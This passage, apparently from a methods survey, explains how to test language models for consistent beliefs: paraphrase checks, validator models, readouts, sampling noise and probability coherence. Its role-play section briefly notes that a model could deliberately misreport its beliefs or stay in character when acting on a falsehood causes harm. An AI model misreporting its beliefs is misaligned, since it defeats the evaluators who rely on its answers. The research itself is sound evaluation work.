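If the test asks how probable each sentence is, the correct constraint is different. Anyone who saved 10% with a coupon got a discount, but a person can get a discount in other ways. The coupon sentence can therefore be less probable than the discount sentence, but not more. A model that gives the discount sentence a probability of 0.3 and the coupon sentence 0.1 is coherent, but a test that required equal probabilities would record a violation of 0.2.

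A slight change of meaning can reverse the correct answer. Another problem is whether "You are too lazy to get out of bed" makes it more or less acceptable to cancel a job interview. One crowdworker reworded the sentence to say that the person was too sick to get up. The researchers rejected this version because illness, unlike laziness, is a good excuse.

One of the researchers checked every paraphrase in context. Another researcher and two outsiders then judged a sample of 100. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa corrects for chance using the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

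Srikanth and colleagues also considered automatic checks for equivalence but found them too strict. An overly strict check removes valid paraphrases that differ a lot from the original, and these may be the ones that are difficult for models. In three of the four datasets, a RoBERTa model was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones, which differed more from the original wording. A test that keeps only very close paraphrases may therefore overstate a model's consistency.

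### Generated questions and validator models

A tester who generates thousands of questions can have a second model, a *validator*, check them. For their negation benchmark, Yoon and colleagues used a program to make 126,756 negated questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Their validator, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked whether each question was grammatical, had one clear interpretation, and negated the whole original statement. It accepted 82.9% of them.

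A pass rate shows only how often the validator approves. A validator that accepted everything would have a pass rate of 100%, whatever the quality of the questions. People have to check a sample of the accepted questions to estimate how many faulty ones remain in the test.

Three of the researchers checked 240 of the generated questions. They almost always agreed about grammar and clarity, but all three agreed in only 77% of cases on whether the negation covered the whole statement. The majority verdict matched GPT-5.6 Luna's in 84.6% of cases. The kappa between the majority and the model was only 0.334, which implies that two judges marking questions at random with the same pass rates would agree about 77% of the time, because most questions pass.

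Most of the disputes were about "never", which appeared in 84% of the questions that the validator failed on this criterion. Unlike "What is not the capital of India?", the question "What is never the capital of India?" brings in time. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the validator was strict. If so, it mostly discarded usable questions, and the remaining set is cleaner than the low kappa suggests.

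GPT-5.6 Luna, which validated the questions, was also one of the eight models tested. If it misunderstands some kind of negation, it may approve a faulty question and later misread it in the same way when answering. A validator that is not among the tested models would avoid this overlap, though it could still make the same mistakes as they do.

### Auditing violations

Reading a sample of the violations shows how many of them are real. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did this in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. *Metamorphic testing* is a software engineering term for checking how a program's output changes when its input changes in a known way. The researchers ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, and 18% produced a violation. They read 967 violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults.

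*LLMORPH* (2026), a later paper on the testing software, reports that the rate of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Most false alarms came from faulty changes to the input. For example, a program meant to add a harmless spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Some substitutions were valid for one task but not for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change which building a question is about, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the model's positivity rating.

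Cho and colleagues took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare violations had as much influence on the 62% as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 0.62 therefore would not give a valid corrected failure rate. To correct the overall score, an auditor should draw violations at random from the whole set, or weight each combination by its number of violations.

A constraint can be good even if models often violate it. One relation in the study swaps the two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and requires the model to give the opposite relationship. The models violated it in 80% of tests, but Cho and colleagues list it among the relations with few false alarms.

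Repeating the test doesn't filter out false constraints either. When the researchers ran the failed tests again, for a total of ten runs, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time, as did 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change in the input. If a model reliably answers that penguins can't fly, it will violate the false rule in every run, which will look like persistent inconsistency.

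Auditing violations also can't reveal undeserved passes. In the penguin example, the stereotyping model has no violations to read, so it keeps its score of 100%. It is better to check a random sample of the constraints themselves, preferably before running any model. At least two people should judge each constraint independently by looking for a case in which the "forbidden" answers would all be true. Researchers should report the judges' raw agreement and kappa, and what happened to the constraints they disagreed about.

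### Using necessary truths

Another remedy is to choose constraints that hold whatever the facts about the world are, such as negation and the probability identities. All the checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* are of this type.

However, the questions may not express the intended relation. A forecasting question includes a deadline and detailed criteria for deciding the outcome, and a generated "negation" might accidentally change one of these, so that both questions could have the answer Yes. The forecasting study therefore uses a second model call to reject sets with the wrong structure, such as a pair in which one question's criteria don't negate the other's. This step needs the same human checks as any other validator.

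Necessary truths also constrain fewer beliefs. They can show that a model gives incompatible probabilities for an election, but not whether its beliefs about birds, wings and flight are consistent. Testing those beliefs requires rules about the world, and the tester has to establish either that the rules are true or that the model accepts them.

### Rules that the model accepts

If a model accepts p and the rule "if p then q" but denies q, its answers can't all be true, even if the rule is false. For example, a model contradicts itself if it accepts that a penguin is a bird and that a penguin can fly if it is a bird, but denies that a penguin can fly. If it rejects the rule, there is no contradiction.

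Asking a model whether it accepts a constraint separates inconsistency from ignorance. Suppose a model says that whales are mammals but don't breathe air. These answers violate the tester's rule that all mammals breathe air. But if the model denies that rule, its answers are consistent with each other, and the problem is a mistaken belief about mammals.

Kassner and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a system could ask the model for its rules instead of relying on an outside list, though they warned of extra noise. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built such a system, called REFLEX, in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023). The model proposes statements that would support an answer, then judges whether each statement is true and whether together they imply the answer. This can reveal conflicts that are entirely among the model's own answers. In one case, the model accepted that heating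 ice melts it, that melting ice produces a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it denied that conclusion.

"Do birds fly?" is unsuitable wording for the rule question, because a model can answer yes and still deny that penguins fly without contradicting itself. "Can every bird fly?" works, as does "If a penguin is a bird, does it follow that a penguin can fly?"

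Asking about the rule introduces additional errors. Suppose that each recorded answer differs from the model's settled answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. For a penguin, a model with correct settled answers should say Yes to "bird", No to the rule and No to "can fly". It will produce the forbidden combination if only its answer about the rule is wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.5% of the time. This is still far better than imposing the false rule, which the same model would violate 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of the time. But the extra question also makes the test miss more real conflicts. If a model's settled answers are Yes to p and the rule but No to q, the three-question test detects the conflict 86% of the time, compared with 90% for a two-question test that uses the same rule.

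Models also accept bad rules. In a review of 50 questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly, about 10% of the failures involved an incorrect rule, and some of these came from confusing "some" with "all". One rule was that if some animals catch their prey with trickery and a spider is an animal, then spiders catch their prey with trickery. A model that accepts this rule and its premises but denies the conclusion is inconsistent, though the mistake may be the rule itself. REFLEX can then reject the rule and keep the model's other answers.

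A model could avoid every violation by rejecting every rule, so the report should give the share of rules the model accepted. Adding some rules that are true by definition, such as "if a sparrow is a bird, then a sparrow is an animal", will show whether the model rejects rules it should accept.

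## How the way of asking changes the result

Even when every constraint is true, the number of violations depends on the readout. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that when the small model Gemma-2-2B continues the sentence "Olives are a kind of", its most probable next word is "fruit". But when asked "Do you think olives are fruit?", it answers No. A tester who used only one of these readouts would record the opposite belief from a tester who used the other.

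### Eight readouts

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model treats sparrows as birds. If the software returns token probabilities, the tester can enter "A sparrow is a kind of" and look up the probability of "bird" as the next word. The tester can also score whole sentences by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens, and compare "A sparrow is a bird" with "A sparrow is a fish". Another option is to consider only a short list of words, such as "bird", "fish" and "mammal", and take the most probable one.

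Other readouts use only the text the model writes. The tester can require a Yes or No, ask for a probability between 0 and 1, or ask an open question ("What kind of animal is a sparrow?") and work out which answer the reply implies. The model can reason before answering any of these questions, but the tester keeps only the final answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The tester runs statements labelled true or false through the model, trains the probe to separate the two groups, and then applies it to "A sparrow is a bird". *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

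Finally, the tester can infer a belief from a choice. For example, a bet might cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if sparrows are birds. A model that maximizes expected profit should accept the bet only if it gives that statement a probability above 0.6.

| Readout | Needs | How it can hide a conflict | How it can create a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Access to probabilities | It leaves out whatever the model would write next | Common words and phrasings score higher, whether or not they are true |
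| Restricted list | Access to probabilities, a list of answers | It discards conflicting answers that are not on the list | It forces a choice when the model's preferred word is not on the list |
| Forced yes or no | Text output | 0.55 and 0.95 both become Yes | A preference for one word violates negation |
| Free text | A way to interpret replies | The model gives one answer, although it might accept several | The tester or judge misreads a reply |
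| Stated probability | A way to extract the number | Round numbers conceal small differences | Rounding three equal chances to 0.3 makes them add up to 0.9 |
| Answer after reasoning | Longer outputs, repeated runs | The model can work out related answers and make the final one fit | Different reasoning can lead to different answers |
| Probe | Access to activations, labelled statements | The probe may learn distinctions that the model's answers don't reflect | The probe may react to wording such as "not" |
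| Choice or bet | An assumption about the model's goals | A model that declines every bet never contradicts itself | A miscalculated bet looks like a different belief |

### How a restricted list makes the test easier

ParaRel, the paraphrase test for BERT and similar models, restricts the model's answers to a list. BERT can otherwise fill a gap with any word in its vocabulary, so it might complete "*Homeland* premiered on…" with "tv", which fits the sentence but isn't a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore allowed only words that were the correct answer for some subject in the same relation. For places of birth, the list contains cities such as Paris, London and Tokyo.

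Suppose a model's most probable completion is "tv" for one wording and "television" for the other, and Showtime is the highest-ranked network for both. Restricting the answers to a list of networks then turns two different outputs into the same answer. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the list makes the task easier, and infer that consistency would be even lower without it. Even with the list, their best model gave the same answer for only 61.1% of pairs of wordings.

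Limiting the model to a list of candidate answers can also turn a matching pair of answers into a mismatch. For example, a model that outputs "tv" for both wordings may choose two different networks when "tv" is not on the list. The length of the list also affects how often answers match by chance. Two random choices match half the time with two options, but 2% of the time with 50, so a report should state how many candidates each question had.

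### Measured probabilities and prompted answers

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared token probabilities with answers to questions about language. For example, a tester can measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give the same probabilities if a model's answers perfectly reflected its predictions, but they gave different ones in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The correlation weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Direct measurement was usually at least as accurate as prompting, so Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong prompted answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

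*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, both by comparing the sentences' probabilities and by prompting the models. Comparing probabilities was more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for larger ones. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of about 0.25. For example, if two methods were each right on 90% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

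Song and colleagues also found no evidence that a model's prompted answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. A prompted answer is therefore not a reliable report of the model's own token probabilities, even when it is correct.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared three ways of getting a judgement from 17 Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The test has 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences identified the natural reply more often than chance in every model, and worked best in the small ones. However, the highest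 score, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences. Asking for a Yes or No about each sentence separately was generally the weakest method.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasis marks unprompted, so the probabilities partly measure how unusual the sentence is as an output. To test this, he replaced the capitals and other standard marks with random symbols. Accuracy fell more for sentence probabilities than for forced choices, which now did significantly better in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five. This matters for consistency tests because many reformulations are unusual. For example, a rule's contrapositive may get a lower sentence probability than the rule itself just because people seldom write that way.

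### Producing an answer and checking it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "What is 7 + 8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce *generator-validator consistency*, the agreement between a model's answers and its judgments of whether those answers are correct.

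If the tester asks the model whether its own answer is correct, a model that always says "correct" scores 100%. To prevent this, the researchers asked for both correct and incorrect answers in some tasks, so that the consistent verdict was sometimes True and sometimes False. In others, they asked the model to choose between two options in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict then scores about 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8% and GPT-3.5 79.1%. GPT-4's score ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0% on a task about writing in character.

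Some of these failures may not be contradictions. If a model is asked to write a wrong sum but writes a right one, its later answer of "True" is correct but counts as inconsistent. A tester can avoid this by supplying the wrong answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues extended the comparison to answers that the model is unlikely to produce. For each candidate answer, they computed two log-odds:

- producing it: log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the answer's first token
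- accepting it: log [P(Yes) / P(No)], when the model is asked whether the answer is correct

For Gemma-2-2B and questions such as whether a poodle is a mammal, the correlation between the two readouts was 0.76 over all candidates, but only 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The overall figure is higher partly because both readouts distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The figures within each group measure how well the readouts agree beyond that distinction.

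The gap persists in newer work. *UQ* (2025) found that the difference between models' accuracy in answering hard questions and in checking answers tends to widen as models improve, though this measures accuracy, not contradictions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trains models to make their answers match their own verdicts.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how such conflicts arise during training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on a new answer to the same question, the models produced it but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

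After an update, a model may accept both the old answer and the new one. An open question can hide this conflict because the model gives only one answer. A separate yes/no question about each answer can reveal it. If only one answer can be correct, saying yes to both violates mutual exclusion. Real updates often introduce a new answer without retracting the old one. For example, an article about a new office-holder may never say that the previous one has left. A tester should therefore ask about both answers.

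### First tokens and written answers

Many multiple-choice tests take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the first token, without letting the model finish its answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with the full written answers of six models. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. One reason is that a model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, so the letter with the highest probability isn't what it would have written.

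The example in the prompt also affected the first token. When a sample question ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while its written answers were more evenly spread. This bias toward C makes answers to paraphrased questions look consistent if the options stay in the same order, but makes the model's opinions appear to change if the tester shuffles them.

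Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. For five of the six models, the written answers were more stable than the first-token answers. Some of this stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses every time never changes its answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers already matched.

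Written answers need careful parsing. In the study by Wang and colleagues, simple text matching identified the chosen option in 55% of a hand-labelled test set, while a classifier trained on such replies identified it in 99%. Deciding whether two longer replies contradict each other is even harder.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when Gemma 4 31B writes out its work on school maths problems, it gives its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth choice, hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the 0.995 reflects the model's habits of phrasing, not its confidence in its solution.

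### Stated beliefs and actions

A model's actions can also conflict with its stated beliefs. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about unresolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured beliefs from the probabilities the models stated and from token probabilities. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen.

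The direction of the bets matched the measured beliefs at most 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet the wrong way in a majority of cases. But the bets agreed well with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising its expected logarithm, which favours smaller bets, the directions under the two goals had a correlation of about 85 to 90%. A test that used only bets would have missed their conflict with the measured beliefs.

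The market price is new information, so a model might reasonably revise its estimate in response. This could explain why some bets were too small. It doesn't easily explain bets in the wrong direction, because a model that moves from 70% part of the way towards a market price of 50% should still bet on the event. Most of the models also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so general confusion about betting doesn't fully explain the results either.

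Yamin and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities capture the information a model uses to make decisions, without assuming what its preferences are. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients, and asked for the probability of a condition in one call and a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability includes everything the model has inferred about the condition, also knowing its decision should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis.

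The decisions contained information beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others. For the stronger models, stated probabilities were therefore fairly good but incomplete summaries of the models' information about the diagnosis.

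The study also compared the standard request for a probability with one that told the model it would be scored by squared error. Both requests are for the same belief. The table shows how much the answers varied when the standard prompt was repeated, and how far apart the two prompts' answers were. The last column gives the difference that random variation alone would produce, calculated as √2 times the standard deviation because both answers vary.

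| Model | Standard deviation within one prompt | Root-mean-square difference between prompts | Difference expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.136 |

Only Llama's answers differed more between prompts than noise would explain. This comparison is rough because the two columns may not be fully comparable. If the runs were independent, the difference between prompts should be at least as large as the standard deviation within one prompt, but it is smaller for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

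Llama's answers about diabetes show why repeating one prompt is not enough. They looked stable across repeats, with a standard deviation of only 0.040, but switching to the other prompt changed them by 0.252.

### Separate calls and shared conversations

To test whether a model's beliefs are consistent, the tester should ask related questions in separate calls, so that the model cannot match its earlier answers. Suppose a model answers Yes to each of two paraphrases 70% of the time. In separate calls, its answers will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In one conversation, it can copy its first answer, so the two answers can agree 100% of the time even though the first is as uncertain as before.

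Putting all the questions in one prompt has the same effect, and so does a memory feature that carries information between conversations. Yamin and colleagues used separate calls to avoid this. In studies of people, stating a belief can influence the decision that follows, and researchers cannot make a person forget the first question.

A shared conversation is the right choice for testing how well a model keeps track of what it has said, updates its beliefs or resists pressure. To study updating, Pal and colleagues gave a model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared the model's new probability with the one calculated from its own earlier estimates using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The average squared difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.25, or typical gaps of about 0.24 to 0.5.

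The researchers also told models their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should defend its more confident answers more often. The score is +1 if a model always follows this pattern and −1 if it does the reverse. On SimpleQA's factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.636 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but −0.891 when they used token probabilities.

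### Belief or role-play

One objection to all readouts based on a model's answers is that they cannot distinguish a belief from a role. A capable model told to pretend that sparrows are fish can say so in a yes/no answer, choose "fish" from a list, and reason to the same conclusion. Its answers may be perfectly consistent, and a tester who didn't know about the instruction would record a belief that sparrows are fish. A model might also play along without being told to, if the prompt states something absurd as a fact. Betting doesn't solve the problem, because a model can bet in character. Yamin and colleagues accept that even a model that passes their tests could deliberately misreport its beliefs.

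An instruction to pretend is part of how the tester measures belief, and the tester can leave it out. If the tester asks plain questions, with no persona or false statement in the prompt, the model has no obvious role to play, and its answers are reasonable evidence of what it normally treats as true. This argument is a good defence of ordinary consistency tests, but it is weaker when researchers have trained a model to accept a false statement and want to know whether it now believes it, because the training may have taught it to play along. They can ask questions where acting on the false statement would cause harm, hoping the model will drop the role, but some models stay in character even then.

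### Choosing a readout and checking it with another

The tester should choose one main readout before the test and write down the full prompt, the order of the options, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for interpreting replies. The readout should match the system's intended use. For example, decisions suit a system that will recommend treatments, and stated probabilities suit one that will make forecasts. A small trial on questions outside the test set can reveal parsing problems. Changing the readout after seeing the results may favour the result the tester hoped for.

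The tester should then retest a random subset of the constraints with a second kind of readout, such as an open question alongside a forced yes or no. Both readouts need fresh calls and the same number of runs, so random variation affects them equally. With 200 applicable constraints, a violation rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The report should give the violation rate under each readout for this subset, and the share of questions that received the same answer under both. The share is needed because two readouts can both have a 10% violation rate but produce violations in different cases. The two rates shouldn't be averaged, because if one is 10% and the other 25%, the average wouldn't describe the model under either readout.

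## Separating inconsistency from sampling noise

A model that answers Yes to a prompt 70% of the time gives different answers in 42% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the tester runs the prompt once and a paraphrase once, and the rewording has no effect, the answers will differ just as often. The test would then record a high rate of inconsistency due only to sampling noise.

### Subtracting the noise

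To find out how much disagreement the rewording adds, the tester has to run each prompt more than once. Let p1 and p2 be the rates at which the model answers Yes to two prompts that should get the same answer. With separate calls, the disagreement rates are:

- across prompts: p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = p1 + p2 − 2p1p2
- within prompts, on average: ½[2p1(1 − p1) + 2p2(1 − p2)] = p1 + p2 − p1² − p2²

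Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p1² + p2² − 2p1p2, which is (p1 − p2)².

With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, answers to different prompts disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time. Answers to the same prompt disagree 18% of the time for one prompt and 48% for the other, or 33% on average. The difference is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between the rates. For a statement and its negation, which should get opposite answers, the same steps give (p1 + p2 − 1)².

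The tester doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Chance differences between the estimates make the squared gap too large. With m runs per prompt, its expected value is

(p1 − p2)² + [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/m.

| Runs per prompt | Expected squared gap, true rates 0.7 and 0.7 | Expected squared gap, true rates 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
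| 2 | 0.21 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.156 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.093 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.09 |

With one run per prompt, a model whose Yes-rate is unaffected by rewording looks exactly like one whose Yes-rate drops by 30 points. Even with five runs per prompt, sampling noise gives the unaffected model an expected squared gap of 0.084 between its two measured Yes-rates, equivalent to a 29-point difference.

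To remove the bias, the tester subtracts [q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2)]/(m − 1), where q1 and q2 are the estimated rates, which requires at least two runs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derive the same excess for the square of a single estimated rate and note that counting only pairs of different trials avoids it.

The corrected value for one pair of prompts can be negative. For example, if both prompts get three Yeses in five runs, the corrected value is 0 − 0.12 = −0.12. The tester should keep such values when averaging over many pairs, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upward again.

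A model can answer Yes at different rates to two prompts and still have the same majority answer to both. With Yes rates of 0.9 and 0.6, both majority answers are Yes. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the majority answers conflict, although the squared gap is only 0.01. The share of pairs with conflicting majority answers is therefore useful to report alongside the corrected gap.

Implications need different treatment. If a model answers Yes 70% of the time to each of "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Is a sparrow an animal?", separate calls will violate the implication, with Yes to the first and No to the second, in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs. But the same rates are possible without any violations, since a model could answer Yes to both questions 70% of the time and No to both otherwise. Violations are unavoidable only if the "if" part has the higher Yes-rate, and the smallest possible violation rate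 is then the difference between the two rates.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the matter

Setting the temperature to 0 hides the distribution of answers, even though it seems to remove the noise. If a model favours Yes by 51% to 49% under one wording and No by 51% to 49% under another, it will contradict itself on every run because of a two-point shift. If it gives Yes 95% under one wording and 55% under the other, it will answer Yes both times, and the tester will miss a 40-point shift. Messing (2026) adds in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that, when models write out their reasoning, temperature 0 can lock in early tokens that don't represent the model's wider range of answers.

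A served model's output can also vary at temperature 0, because the number of requests processed together (the batch size) affects the order of addition and therefore the rounding. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines explains that a server would return the same results if it received the same set of requests again, but a tester controls only one of those requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes the same point and disputes the common view that rounding and parallel hardware fully explain the variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the problem in November 2026. Testers who run an open model themselves can fix the order of addition, though in Thinking Machines' trial this increased the time for 1,000 short texts from 26 to 42 seconds.

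These effects are largest for tokens with intermediate probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran ten questions on four small models, in batches with other questions, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts don't depend on the temperature setting, so they also add a little to the variation at higher temperatures.

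Faghih and colleagues put 6,596 wordings of 902 school maths problems to four model set-ups twice, both times at temperature 0. From one run to the next, 1.2% to 2.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The share of a problem's wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems, a higher rate because each problem had several wordings. A 2% rate of conflict at temperature 0 could therefore be entirely noise, so testers need repeated runs at this setting too.

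### Persistent incoherence in probabilities

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied a noise correction to stated probabilities from seven recent models. The study tests the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum runs over the possible states z of something the model isn't told. Potash's motivation was Scientist AI, a proposed system from the organisation LawZero that would predict instead of act, and whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. The study asks whether current models are coherent without such training.

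In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. The unknown is whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probability of this is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

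0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call. The *residual* r is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the value that its other answers imply. If the direct answer is 0.40 and the other answers imply 0.31, the residual is 0.39. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

Some items appeared in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For case i and wording k, Potash assumes

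r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k),

where μ is the part of the residual that stays the same across wordings and e is noise with variance σ². The variance among a case's three residuals, averaged over all cases, gives an estimate of σ². Averaging three residuals reduces the noise variance to σ²/3 but doesn't eliminate it. Potash therefore squares each case's average residual, takes the mean over all cases, and subtracts σ²/3. The square root of the result is the *persistent residual*.

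Suppose a case has residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their average is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and their variance is 0.09. If all cases were this noisy, the correction would be 0.03, leaving 0.01. Residuals of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same average but a variance of only 0.01, so about 0.037 would remain.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Noise (σ) | Persistent residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
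| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally incoherent by the mean size of their residuals, and are about equally noisy. But GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Asking Gemini again wouldn't help, because its residuals scatter around values other than zero.

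The evidence for this difference is weak. The persistent residuals come from 83 cases built from 57 items, and the two intervals overlap widely. The published figures also imply that subtracting noise removed almost nine tenths of the mean square of GLM's averaged residuals, compared with about half for Gemini. A modest error in the noise estimate would therefore change GLM's result a lot. The study does show persistent incoherence in Gemini, DeepSeek, Haiku and, to a small extent, GPT-6.1 Sol, since their intervals exclude zero.

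DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual. This can happen because the persistent residual is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large values, and DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items (median residual 0.013) but far off on a few. The two columns also cover different sets of items.

In most models, the direction of the persistent residual varied from item to item, so a fixed adjustment, such as lowering every direct answer slightly, would not remove it. When the prompt stated every number and the situation was simple, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. When the prompt gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually", and the claim combined several linked parts, the average reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. All seven models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible states add up to 1. In every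 model, larger residuals went with larger errors.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest mean residuals and used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers.

Potash calls σ "rewording noise", but the study ran each wording only once, so σ combines the effect of wording with variation between runs of the same prompt. GLM's 0.53 could come from sensitivity to small changes in phrasing, from random sampling, or from both.

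### Items, wordings and runs

To separate these sources, a tester needs several wordings of each item and several runs of each wording. The total variance of the answers is then the sum of three parts:

- **item**: the variance of the items' average answers
- **wording**: the variance of the wordings' average answers within an item, averaged over items
- **run**: the variance between runs of the same wording, averaged over wordings and items

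For a single yes/no item with two wordings and Yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the wording part of the variance is (0.3/2)² = 0.0225 and the run part is (0.09 + 0.24)/2 = 0.165. The total is 0.1875, and wording contributes 12% of it. The item part usually isn't a sign of inconsistency, because different questions have different correct answers.

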